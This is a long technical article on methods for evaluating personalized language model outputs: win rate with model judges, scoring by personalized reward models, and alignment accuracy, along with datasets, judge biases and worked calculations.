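# Evaluating personalized language model outputs: win rate, reward-model rating and alignment accuracy

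## What the three methods measure

A personalized language model adapts its answers to the person using it. It may draw on a description of the user in the prompt, a memory of earlier conversations, or extra training on choices the user has made. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that some form of personalization is now standard in AI services with hundreds of millions of users. Researchers commonly use three automatic methods to check whether it benefits those users. *Win rate* is the share of comparisons in which an evaluator prefers the system's output to a baseline's output for the same user and prompt. *Rating* is a numerical score that a second model gives to a single output without comparing it to another. *Alignment accuracy* is the share of ready-made response pairs that a model ranks in the same order as the user.

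### Why one answer key will not do

Many language-model benchmarks use a key to decide which answers are right. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu et al., 2025) gives a prompt that no key can settle: "What happens after death?" One imagined user wants a biological answer about the end of brain activity and organ function. Another wants Christian teaching and comfort, with a promise from the Gospel of John. Each would be unhappy with the other's answer. The survey's gene-editing example is probably more typical. One user wants efficacy figures and off-target effects, and another wants the technique described as a smart eraser for the DNA recipe. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah et al., 2025) distinguishes questions with a ground truth from open-ended prompts, where many good answers exist and people differ over which is best.

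An answer key built from a crowd's choices reflects the group's preferences rather than each person's. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that when one scoring model is fitted to everyone's pooled choices, its predicted preference for any pair in the data equals the share of the votes. If 70 of 100 people choose the longer answer, the model predicts a 70% chance of that choice for each of the 100, including the 30 who chose the shorter one.

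It is harder to measure how much real users' preferences differ from the aggregate. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranks models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, and correlates each personal ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, but only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores, a closely related method. The paper presents this as strong evidence against aggregate rankings. It is believable that personal rankings differ from the overall one, but the size of the reported difference is less so, because some of it is surely noise. A user could qualify with 25 votes spread over as many as 20 models, and two formulas applied to the same votes should not disagree this much.

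### Standing in for the user

A user who wants short, practical advice asks two systems, "How can I improve my public speaking skills?" System A has no information about the user. Its answer begins with ancient Greece and Aristotle, then discusses ethos, pathos and logos. The question and this answer come from an illustration by Guan and colleagues. System B has information about the user and recommends specific techniques, such as starting with a relevant story and keeping to ten slides, twenty minutes and 30-point type. A working evaluation should show that this user prefers System B's answer, even though a student of rhetoric might prefer System A's.

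Here, System B is the *system under test*, which means the model together with any prompt and memory that personalize it. The *user profile* is whatever the system or an evaluator receives about the user: stated preferences, demographics, past messages or past choices. A detailed profile can still lack the relevant preferences. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) notes that you can infer little about which drinks someone likes from knowing they are a doctor. Similarly, a profile with the user's age and job may contain nothing about whether the user prefers short answers.

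Asking the user is the surest way to learn which answer they prefer. A *first-person judgment* is a preference stated by the user for whom the system wrote the output, and Dong and colleagues call it the gold standard for personalization. These judgments take effort to collect. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had first rated model answers two years earlier, and had each of them talk to four models without knowing which was which. The session lasted 52 minutes on average.

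A *third-person judgment* is a guess at the user's preference by another person, or a model, that has seen the user's profile. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) asked three annotators to compare personalized answers with generic ones on behalf of other people. The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than the generic ones. These ratings are guesses at what the users would prefer, and Zhang and colleagues write that ideally the users would judge the answers themselves.

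A *judge*, in this literature, is a language model instructed to say which of two responses is better, here for a particular user. Its verdicts are third-person too, because they are guesses about somebody else's preferences. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, the judge's verdicts matched users' own choices only about 70% of the time. A judge can also make these guesses from examples instead of a description of the user. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gave the judge examples of one evaluator's earlier verdicts, some with that evaluator's spoken reasons, and asked it to predict the next verdict.

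### From choices to scores

A *personalized reward model* returns a number for a single response, meant to reflect how much one user would like it. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write it as r(x, y, u), where x is the prompt, y the response and u the user. Most preference data consist of choices between responses, so something has to connect choices with scores. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model:

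P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = sigmoid(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training a reward model then means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The standard version uses one r for all users. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives each user a separate r and keeps the same kind of link between score differences and choices.

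Guan and colleagues describe a simple personalized score, R = p · r, which can rank the same texts differently for different users. The vector r rates a response on several dimensions without regard to the user, and the vector p holds the user's stance on each dimension, from −1 to 1. Suppose the dimensions are practicality and theory. System B's public-speaking answer rates 2 and 0, System A's rates 0 and 2, and the user's stances are 0.5 and −0.25. System B's answer then scores 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, and System A's scores −0.25 × 2 = −0.5. Applying the sigmoid function to the difference of 1.5 gives a probability of about 82% that this user picks System B's answer. For a student of rhetoric with the two stances reversed, the probability is about 18%. Real stances shift with context, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, but most work holds them fixed because shifting stances are complicated to model.

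The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the 82% unchanged. A score of 1.0 therefore has no meaning on its own, and the Bradley–Terry model gives no basis for treating one user's 1.0 as equal to another's. The model also assumes that one number per response is enough to represent a person's preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

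The last ingredient is the *reference pair*, which consists of two ready-made responses to one prompt and a label for the one the user prefers. The two public-speaking answers would form such a pair once somebody recorded that the user preferred System B's. Good pairs are hard to make because if one response is plainly worse, any competent model will rank the pair correctly, and the result won't measure personalization. The benchmark *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) addresses this by using pairs in which human evaluators found that both responses were of high general quality and differed only in how well they fit personal preferences. The best reward model on that benchmark ranked 75.94% of the pairs correctly.

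### The three methods side by side

To compute a win rate, the evaluator has both systems answer the public-speaking question, and a judge with the user's profile picks the better answer. The evaluator repeats this over many prompts and users. For a rating, a personalized reward model scores System B's answer independently of System A's. For alignment accuracy, the evaluator uses a stored pair of answers instead of new ones and checks whether a model ranks the answer the user chose above the other.

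| Method | New outputs | Evaluator with information about the user | Labelled pairs | Access to probabilities | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | From the system and a baseline | A judge | None | No | Share of comparisons that the system wins |
| Rating | From the system | A personalized reward model | None for scoring, though training the reward model usually takes them | No | A score for each output |
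| Alignment accuracy | None | None besides the model that does the ranking | Many | Yes for a language model's own probabilities, no for a reward model's scores | Share of pairs in the user's order |

Win rate and reward-model rating measure the quality of what a system writes, while alignment accuracy measures how well a model ranks existing text. A system might correctly rank one answer as better for a user and still write one that suits the user poorly. Alignment accuracy may describe either the system under test or a separate reward model, depending on which one ranks the pairs of answers.

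The grouping follows Guan and colleagues, who sort evaluation methods by whether they require a reference response, a reference pair or a personalized evaluation model. They also separate pairwise methods, which compare two outputs, from pointwise ones. Win rate is the only method they class as pairwise. They class alignment accuracy as pointwise even though it runs on pairs, presumably because the model assigns a value to each response separately before the values are compared. Their list also includes human evaluation and BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an output shares with a reference text.

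Each method has reported weaknesses. Win rate takes a lot of computation and needs a powerful language model as the judge. Reward-model rating is highly sensitive to changes in the prompt, and the reward model needs a lot of training data. Alignment accuracy works only on models that expose their probabilities, and it needs many high-quality reference pairs.

Guan and colleagues list these weaknesses without testing them, and the weaknesses don't match the methods as neatly as the list suggests. They list prompt sensitivity only for rating, but a model judge also works from a prompt, and Dong and colleagues include sensitivity to prompting among the known concerns about model judges. Ranking doesn't require probabilities when a reward model does it. They also fault human evaluation for "high subjectivity", but if the human is the user, that subjectivity is what one wants to measure.

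### The datasets that recur

All three methods need users, but Xie and colleagues note that research on personalization relies heavily on simulated ones because feedback from real people is hard to collect on a large scale. Four datasets are used often. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built PRISM and describe it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced the data that others call P-Soups. Reddit TL;DR is an older collection of summaries with annotator identities, and PersonalLLM is a benchmark by Zollo and colleagues.

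| Dataset | Contents | Users | Where the preferences come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations with 21 models, 68,371 scored responses, a profile of each participant | Real: 1,500 people from 75 countries | The participants' own scores |
| P-Soups | Response pairs for 10,000 instructions, plus 50 evaluation prompts | Simulated: six one-line preferences that combine into eight types | GPT-4 |
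| Reddit TL;DR | Reddit posts, each with two summaries and an annotator's identity | Real, though some experiments replace their choices | The annotators, or a rule that overrides them |
| PersonalLLM | 10,402 prompts with eight responses each | Simulated, in any number | Weighted mixes of ten reward models |

PRISM is the only one of the four that combines first-person judgments with detailed profiles. Participants described themselves and the behaviour they wanted from an AI system, then wrote their own prompts and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number. Because people chose their own topics, two participants rarely judged the same pair of answers, which makes direct disagreement hard to observe. The models also had instructions to stay within 50 words, so PRISM is poorly suited to studying preferences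 for long answers. All the participants spoke English, and the sample skews White, Western and educated.

A "user" in P-Soups is much less detailed. It consists of three instructions, one each for expertise, informativeness and style, such as "concise and to the point, without being verbose". Each dimension has two opposed settings, which gives the eight types, though Li and colleagues treat the six single instructions as six users. GPT-4 chose the preferred responses for training and was also the main judge in the evaluation, so a good result mainly shows that the system follows the instructions as GPT-4 interprets them. Jang and colleagues also hired 24 crowdworkers as a check.

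Zollo and colleagues wanted simulated users with less obvious tastes. They scored every response with ten existing reward models and gave each simulated user a different random weighting of the ten. This produced more varied preferences than prompting a reward model with written personas. In a simulated population of 1,000, the most popular response won a majority for only about half the prompts, compared with close to 90% when they used personas. However, they state that they do not claim to depict human behaviour with high fidelity.

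Li and colleagues kept the annotator identities in the Reddit TL;DR data but replaced the annotators' real choices with assigned preferences. They assigned 70% of the annotators a preference for the longer summary and 30% a preference for the shorter one, then trained on the ten most active, three of whom were in the short group. Under the Bradley–Terry model, always picking the shorter text implies an infinite score gap in its favour, so the ideal summary is empty. The trained model returned empty summaries for those three annotators. Li and colleagues count this as success, and it does show that the model can pick up a hidden rule, but a real reader who likes brevity would still want a summary.

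## Win rate: comparing two outputs for one user

In the public-speaking example, the win rate is how often a judge prefers the answers of System B, which has the user's profile, to those of System A, which has none. Small choices in the procedure can change the win rate by ten points or more, and the judge may not know what the user wants.

### Running the comparison

To find out whether personalization helps, the evaluator first chooses a baseline, usually a *generic baseline*, which receives no information about the user. If System A is the same model as System B but without the profile, the profile accounts for any consistent difference between their answers. If System A is a different model, System B might win simply because it gives better advice on public speaking.

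Both systems then answer the same prompts with the same settings. The prompts should allow answers that suit different tastes, so Jang and colleagues picked 50 open-ended ones by hand and removed phrases that asked for a particular kind of answer, such as one at elementary-school level. The evaluator also needs to decide whether to keep refusals. Dong and colleagues dropped them when testing judges, because people generally dislike refusals whatever their tastes. Someone testing a system should probably keep them, since it is a defect if a profile makes the model refuse more often.

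In their prompt for PRISM, Dong and colleagues give the judge the user's profile, the question and both answers, and instruct it to select the answer this user would most likely prefer. They also request a certainty score from 1 to 100 and describe what each band of twenty points means, with the lowest band reserved for profiles that offer almost no evidence. The exact wording of such a prompt can change the judge's verdicts.

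The evaluator must also decide what information about the user to give the judge. Jang and colleagues gave the judge one preference at a time, with three worked examples (a tie, a clear win and a narrow win). The judge's criterion was the same sentence as the system's instruction, with "Choose" in place of "Generate", so the judge had no more information about the user than the personalized systems did. With real users, the judge can have evidence the system lacks, such as choices the evaluator held back. He and colleagues collected 4,200 preference judgments from 32 trained annotators so that a model could imitate each annotator. They also recorded the annotators' interactions with the interface, because they argue that final choices alone show too little about how a person judges.

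Finally, the judge reads each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. This guards against *position bias*, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a verdict only if it is the same in both orders. Dong and colleagues instead judge each pair once, in a random order. That takes half as many judge calls, but the evaluator can't see which verdicts depended on the order.

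### Counting the verdicts

Suppose the judge reads 100 pairs in both orders. It picks System B both times on 48 prompts and System A both times on 27. On the other 25 the verdict flips, and in this example every flip favours whichever answer came first. The same judge and the same answers can then produce four different win rates for System B:

| Procedure | Calculation | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
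| Judge both orders, discard flips | 48 / (48 + 27) | 64% |
| Judge both orders, count a flip as half a win | (48 + 12.5) / 100 | 60.5% |
| Show B first every time | (48 + 25) / 100 | 73% |
| Show B second every time | 48 / 100 | 48% |

Using a single fixed order is the worst option because it can turn a comfortable win into a narrow loss. Randomizing the order for each pair gives an average win rate of 60.5%, the same as counting each flip as half a win, but adds some noise.

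Discarding flips is common and defensible, but the resulting 64% describes only the 75 prompts on which the judge was consistent. Flips are probably most frequent when the two answers are close in quality, so discarding them widens the margin. Counting each flip as half a win gives a better estimate for the full set of prompts. Ideally the evaluator publishes all three counts (48 wins, 27 losses and 25 flips), so that readers can compute whichever rate they prefer and see how often the order of the answers decided the outcome.

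Huo and colleagues discard the flips and divide a system's wins by the number of remaining pairs, which includes consistent ties. If 10 of the 25 undecided prompts were consistent ties and 15 were flips, B's win rate would be 48/85, or 56%, and A's would be 27/85, or 32%. The two don't add up to 100% because of the ties, so a 56% win rate for B doesn't mean that A won the other 44%.

Dong and colleagues also found that model judges rarely declared a tie when given the option, and they advise against offering it. On their hardest dataset, GPT-4's agreement with the truth fell from 59% to 42% once ties were allowed, although chance agreement also falls, from 50% to 33%, with a third option.

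Jang and colleagues needed a different rule because each of their simulated users has three preferences. The judge compares two answers separately on expertise, informativeness and style. A win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the three scores add up to more than zero, the system wins that prompt for that user. If they add up to less than zero it loses, and a total of zero is a tie. The final figure covers 50 prompts and eight combinations of preferences, or 400 contests, and leaves out the ties:

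win rate = wins / (wins + losses)

This rule ignores how many preferences a system wins by on each prompt. Suppose System B wins on all three preferences for one prompt, but wins on one and loses on two for each of two other prompts. B has won five of the nine single comparisons (56%) but only one of the three prompts (33%). The rule also weights the three preferences equally, so a rambling answer can win by being simple and friendly even if the user cares mostly about brevity. Leaving out ties exaggerates small leads. With 150 wins, 100 losses and 150 ties, the win rate is 60% if ties are left out and 56% if each counts as half a win.

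### How well judges know the user

None of these rules helps if the verdicts are wrong, and researchers often don't check them. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalization from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Seventeen used model judges, and only ten of those tested whether the judges were reliable. Two of the 31 included studies with real end users.

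Dong and colleagues carried out the first careful test in 2024. They gave judges the profiles of real people and compared the judges' guesses with what those people had actually chosen or written. GPT-4, their strongest judge overall, was right 72.5% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The average covers four very different tasks:

| Dataset | What the judge had to identify | With a profile | Without a profile |
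|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | The response that the user wrote | 94.6% | Not tested |
| PRISM | The AI answer that the user scored higher | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| OpinionQA | The user's answer to a survey question with two options | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| Empathetic Conversation | The essay that the user wrote about a news article | 59.1% | 49.8% |

Only PRISM has people choose between two AI answers to their own questions, which is the kind of choice a win rate depends on. Personal Reddit is closer to reading comprehension, because the correct response openly reflects something in the profile, and Dong and colleagues themselves doubt that it represents genuine personalization. GPT-4's average is 65% when Personal Reddit is excluded.

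Even the 73% agreement on PRISM seems to have come mostly from the judge picking the generally better answer, since agreement was 68.5% with no profile. The exact gap is uncertain because the paper attributes this comparison to another model, Command R+, while the with-profile figures match GPT-4's. The profile listed only demographic facts such as age, education and religion, and omitted what PRISM participants had written about how they wanted an AI system to behave. A judge given those statements might well do better.

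Dong and colleagues propose keeping only verdicts where the judge reports high certainty. With a threshold of 80 out of 100, GPT-4's agreement on PRISM rose to 91%, but only 120 of 991 cases passed. This filter probably doesn't select the cases where the judge is right because of what it was told about the user. When GPT-4 was given only the user's religion, it still reported high certainty on 92 cases and was right on 88% of them. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the many PRISM pairs in which one response is so much better that almost anyone would choose it. A win rate computed from those pairs would mostly measure general quality.

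The filter looks more sensible on OpinionQA, where neither answer to a survey question is better in general. GPT-4 expressed high certainty on 480 of about 3,000 cases when given the full profile, and on only 10 when given religion alone.

People predict a user's answers about as well as GPT-4 does when given the same information. Dong and colleagues showed crowdworkers the profiles of the people who gave 300 OpinionQA answers and took the majority guess of three workers for each answer. The majority was right on 190 (63%) and GPT-4 on 187 (62%). Individual workers were right about 60% of the time. This suggests that much of the error comes from gaps in the profiles.

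### Tests with newer judges

Later studies use newer models, richer histories and more first-person judgments, but they measure different things, so they don't show whether the 73% has risen. They do give a better idea of what judges find easy and hard.

Judges do well when they are told what the user wants. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) examines assistants that apply stored preferences where they are irrelevant. In one example, a user asks about buying something for a moody cat, and the assistant's memory that the user enjoys a lively home full of guests makes words like "reunion" and "lively" much more probable in the answer. A GPT-4.1 judge that knew the user's real intent rated the severity of such errors, and its ratings agreed with those of human experts at a weighted kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The experts were also third parties,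 so this result doesn't show that the judge could have inferred the intent by itself.

Agreement is weaker when the judge has to decide how well an output suits someone. *Puda* (2026), which uses browsing data to personalize tasks such as travel planning, compared scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash with those of eight human evaluators. Correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.53 on three measures, including how well the output matched the user's preferences. The paper suggests that the model applied the written criteria strictly, while people relied on context that the criteria left out.

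Giving a judge more of a user's history doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared two judges against listeners' assessments of their own recommendations. One judge had a short written summary of each person's listening, and the other had the full list of shows and episodes. They were about equally good at predicting reactions to single episodes, but the judge with the summary was better at choosing between recommendation models.

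The most discouraging evidence comes from Balepur and colleagues, who built a system that writes literature reports for researchers. It infers a profile from papers the user selects, then proposes actions to tailor the report, such as adding a section on metrics. In a test with simulated users, a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge preferred the personalized actions to generic ones 91% to 95% of the time, depending on which model proposed them. In a pilot with five real users, people liked about 60% of each kind.

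That comparison is loose, because the pilot had only five users and tested an earlier version of the system, and all five did prefer the personalized reports to generic ones. Still, one plausible reason for the gap is that a judge that scores outputs on how well they match the profile can reward tailoring that the user finds irrelevant. The same judge found that 16% to 28% of the personalized actions conflicted with the user's question, compared with about 7% to 11% of the generic ones.

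Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 researchers, who were satisfied with 73% of what the system produced. When they rejected an action, their most common complaint was that it was too narrow. The study also tested whether four model judges could predict which outputs the users had disliked, given six examples and the same material as the users. The test included two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always answering "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. No judge did significantly better. Judging a single output may be harder than comparing two, and Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that another prompt or a specially trained model could succeed.

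Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 are no longer among the best models. A stronger judge may make better use of a profile, but it can't recover a preference that the profile doesn't contain.

### What judge error does to the score

If the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with which system wrote an answer, their effect is easy to calculate. Let w be the share of prompts on which users really prefer System B, and let a be the judge's rate of agreement with users. The judge credits B correctly on a share a of the prompts where users prefer B. It also credits B by mistake on a share 1 − a of the prompts where users prefer A. Adding the two gives:

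observed win rate = a·w + (1 − a)·(1 − w)

With a = 0.73 and w = 0.70, this is 0.511 + 0.081, so a true win rate of 70% appears as 59%. Another way to write the formula is:

observed win rate − 0.5 = (2a − 1)·(w − 0.5)

B's measured lead over an even split is therefore a constant fraction of its true lead, 0.46 when the judge's accuracy a is 0.73. If the judge is right only 60% of the time, the fraction falls to a fifth, so small improvements from personalization would be very hard to detect.

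An evaluator who knows a can reverse the calculation to estimate w, but dividing by 0.46 more than doubles the sampling error. The value of a must be measured on similar users and similar pairs of answers. The 73% from PRISM probably overstates the accuracy of a judge comparing two versions of one model, because many PRISM pairs differ greatly in general quality.

The formula also implies that even if users always preferred B, a judge with 73% agreement and unbiased mistakes would produce a win rate of only 73%. A win rate well above that means either that the judge is more accurate on this task or that its mistakes favour B. Balepur and colleagues obtained 91% to 95%, so one of these must apply, and the lukewarm reaction of their pilot users makes the second more likely.

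Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. The majority of three independent judges, each right 73% of the time, would be right 82% of the time. But judges that work from the same thin profile will share many of their mistakes, so the gain will be smaller.

A vote also may not show how much the result depends on the choice of judges. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) compared answers before and after safety corrections, using a panel of three language models and a panel of three reward models. For one correction method on a set of harmful prompts, the corrected answers won 63% of the time with the language models and 48% with the reward models. The language models looked for harmful content, while the reward models gave general scores. Agreement within each panel was also low. Krippendorff's alpha,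 which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.28 for the language models and 0.43 for the reward models.

### Mistakes that favour one system

A judge's mistakes can reverse the result of a comparison if they favour one system, whereas unbiased mistakes shrink the winner's lead. Suppose users prefer System B's short answers on 60% of prompts, and the judge has *length bias*, a tendency to favour longer text. The judge agrees with users on 95% of the prompts where they prefer System A's longer answer, but on only 55% of those where they prefer B's. Its overall agreement is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 71%, close to GPT-4's result on PRISM. B's measured win rate is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 35%. If the judge had the same overall agreement but unbiased mistakes, B would still have won, with 54%.

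Adding more prompts would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. An overall agreement figure doesn't reveal the problem, so the evaluator should measure agreement separately for the prompts where users preferred each system. Without first-person judgments, the evaluator can still compare B's win rate on prompts where its answer is longer with its win rate on the rest. A large difference doesn't prove bias, since some users like long answers, but it is suspicious if the profiles ask for brevity.

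General quality can have the same effect. One of the six methods that Jang and colleagues compared was ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), except that GPT-4, rather than people, chose the generally better answer. The resulting model has no information about the individual user. RLHF had the lowest average win rate of the six, 43.6%, when GPT-4 judged by the users' stated preferences, but it came first when GPT-4 judged by general helpfulness. A judge that is asked about a user's preferences but favors general helpfulness could therefore move the least personalized method from last place to first.

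*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. It matters for win rates because the judge and the system under test are often the same model or closely related models. If only System B is built on the judge's model, the judge may prefer B's outputs for their style alone.

Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding every response that the judge's own model had written. Evaluators who can't do that could use a judge from another developer, or build both systems on the same model so that neither has the advantage. For similar reasons, a reward model that was used to help choose a system's words is a poor judge of them.

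### How the baseline changes the ranking

The experiments by Jang and colleagues also show how much a ranking can depend on the baseline. They compared every pair of methods, first with GPT-4 as the judge and then with crowdworkers. The table shows how four personalized methods did against two baselines: the original model, which receives no preferences, and the RLHF model. "Prompting" adds the user's preferences to the prompt. "Fine-tuning" trains the model on answers that GPT-4 selected for each preference. "Personalized RL" uses reinforcement learning with the preferences in the prompt. "Merged models" are made by training a separate model for each preference and averaging the models' parameters.

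| Method | GPT-4, against the original model | GPT-4, against RLHF | Crowdworkers, against the original model | Crowdworkers, against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 54.1% | 62.2% | 52.8% | 47.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 57.0% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| Personalized RL | 53.4% | 59.5% | 62.7% | 61.8% |
| Merged models | 59.9% | 54.9% | 60.6% | 55.0% |

With GPT-4 as the judge, merged models have the highest win rate of the four methods against the original model but the lowest against RLHF, so a paper that reported only one baseline could rank them either best or worst. The crowdworkers' rankings vary less, with personalized RL first and prompting last against both baselines. Each win rate is based on only 50 prompts, so differences of two or three points mean little.

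GPT-4 and the crowdworkers picked the same winner in 13 of the 15 possible pairings. They disagreed about prompting against RLHF, where prompting's win rate was 62% under GPT-4 and 47% under the crowdworkers. They also disagreed about merged models against personalized RL, the paper's main comparison, so the choice of judge determines which of the two leading methods wins. Merged models' win rate there was 53% under GPT-4 and 44% under the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' judgments don't settle the matter, since they too were judging on behalf of imaginary users.

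### When win rates go in circles

Testing every system against one baseline would be safer if win rates were *transitive*, meaning that whenever X beats Y and Y beats Z, X also beats Z. They don't have to be, even with a perfect judge. Suppose three systems rank as follows on the three preferences of a single P-Soups user:

| Rank | Expertise | Informativeness | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | X | Y | Z |
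| Middle | Y | Z | X |
| Worst | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on expertise and style, Y beats Z on expertise and informativeness, and Z beats X on informativeness and style. Under the counting rule that adds up wins and losses across preferences, each system beats one rival and loses to the other, so no system is best. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. It can also arise across users. If the three columns were three people with one vote each, X would have a 67% win rate against Y, as would Y against Z and Z against X.

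The results of Jang and colleagues contain no such cycle under either judge, but they also don't fit a single scale of strength. With GPT-4 as the judge, RLHF won 55.5% of its contests with the original model, and prompting won 54.1%. If Bradley–Terry scores described the methods well, prompting would win about 49% of its contests with RLHF, but it won 62%. Some of that gap may be noise, given the 50 prompts, but it is a reason to compare two systems directly when choosing between them.

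With more candidates, the evaluator can compare every pair and look for cycles. This takes 15 comparisons for six systems, whereas using one of the six as a baseline for the others takes five. Jang and colleagues summarize their 15 comparisons by averaging each method's win rate over its five opponents. That average also depends on the choice of opponents, because adding a weak system helps the methods that beat it most often.

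## Rating: scoring each output with a personalized reward model

A personalized reward model can score an output without comparing it to another. To compare six systems on 50 prompts for eight users, it scores 2,400 outputs, while a judge that compares every pair of systems in both orders makes 12,000 comparisons. Adding a seventh system requires 400 more scores and leaves the others unchanged. Position bias can't arise if the model scores one output at a time, and because the scores are graded, they can distinguish a narrow lead from a wide one. Scores also can't form a cycle, even if the user prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

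In exchange, someone has to build a reward model that reflects each user, and the numbers it returns are easy to misread.

### Making a reward model personal

The simplest design is the weighted sum that Guan and colleagues describe, written here with weights w in place of stances:

R = w · r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Suppose a model scores answers from 0 to 10 on practicality, brevity and theory. System B's public-speaking answer gets 8, 7 and 2, and System A's gets 3, 4 and 9. The user who wants short, practical advice has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

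- System B: 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.1
- System A: 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.9

Positive weights can't represent dislike, so a user who hates theory still gives System A some credit for it unless the weight is zero. Stances avoid this problem because they can be negative.

*PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same formula to every token (a word or piece of a word) as a model generates text, so the score can guide the text as well as rate it. If the user's preferences change, only the formula's weights need updating.

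People often can't say what their weights are, so *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns them from people's choices. An existing reward model first turns each prompt-response pair into a list of 4,096 numbers. A learned matrix reduces the list to a few basis scores, which are used like the scores for practicality and brevity but have no names. Training fits the matrix and all the users' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a new user, the method freezes the matrix and fits only that person's weights.

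*FaST* (2025) scores responses on a fixed list of features, with a separate frozen model for each feature. It learns only one weight per feature, using a questionnaire in which the user picks a favourite among several responses, but it will miss any preference that the list doesn't cover.

Two other learned designs often serve as baselines. PAL gives each user an ideal point in an abstract space and scores a response by its distance from that point. VPL compresses a user's past choices into a short code, which the reward model takes as input along with the response. When Bose and colleagues gave PAL and VPL more examples from new users, the accuracy of both methods barely changed, while LoRe's kept rising.

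A more direct approach is to train a separate reward model for each user. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits each model to one person's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula and collects the models in a bank. This approach assumes nothing about what users have in common, so each model has to learn everything from one person's data.

The evaluator can also put a written profile in the prompt of a single shared model. *Personalized RewardBench* derives a persona summary from a person's history on Chatbot Arena and gives it to a Bradley–Terry reward model together with the question and the response. The model can then score responses for a new user from a description alone. However, if nearly everyone prefers the same answer in most training pairs, the model can do well by learning general quality and ignoring the profile.

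### Models that write out the user's criteria

A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a score. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) present an early example, PerSE, in *Learning Personalized Alignment for Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation*. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight model LLaMA-2 to read a few of a reviewer's past movie reviews, write the review the reviewer might give a new plot, and score the plot from 1 to 10. They also summarized the plots and changed the names, because language models can memorize the scores of well-known films.

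For reviewers not in the training data, PerSE's scores had a correlation of 0.345 with the real ones, compared with 0.315 for GPT-4. But averaging the reviewer's three past scores, without using the plot, gave 0.301. This baseline assigns the same score to every plot a given person reviews, so it can't be used to compare System A with System B. Much of PerSE's correlation may also come from recognizing generous and harsh reviewers.

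In a second test, Wang and colleagues removed that advantage by having the models predict which of two story plots a person preferred on aspects such as surprise and the quality of the ending. PerSE was right 60% of the time and GPT-4 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. PerSE had apparently learned a little about individual taste.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba developed a more elaborate model in *P-GenRM* (2026). It reads three of a user's past choices and any stated preferences, then describes what the user probably wants in the current situation. It turns this description into weighted criteria and scores the candidate responses against them. The weights can change with the topic. When one PRISM participant asked for music recommendations, the model gave fluency 15 points out of 100 and creativity 10. When the same person asked whether people are responsible for immoral actions,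 it gave fluency 20 points and added a new criterion, philosophical engagement, worth 15.

The training has three stages:

1. **Imitation.** OpenAI's o3 model writes evaluations from users' past choices and stated preferences. P-GenRM learns to imitate the ones that pass a filter.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** P-GenRM now has to infer the stated preferences from past choices. It earns 1 point for scoring the user's chosen response above the rejected one, and up to 0.5 for an evaluation that, according to a judge, covers what the user said they wanted.
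3. **Harder pairs.** The share of difficult pairs gradually rises, and only the correct ranking earns points.

P-GenRM can also use the histories of similar users when it rates a response. Before testing, it sorts people into 50 clusters by their inferred preferences. It then produces, for example, 16 evaluations for the user and eight from the histories of similar people in the same cluster. The final score is the average of the first group plus the average of the second.

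The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter version and some alternatives of the same size scored the user's chosen response higher. SynthesizeMe, the strongest earlier personalized method on Chatbot Arena, writes a persona from past choices and adds it to a reward model's prompt.

| Reward model | Chatbot Arena (131 users) | PRISM (720 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no information about the user | 67.2% | 63.3% |
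| Fine-tuned, with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
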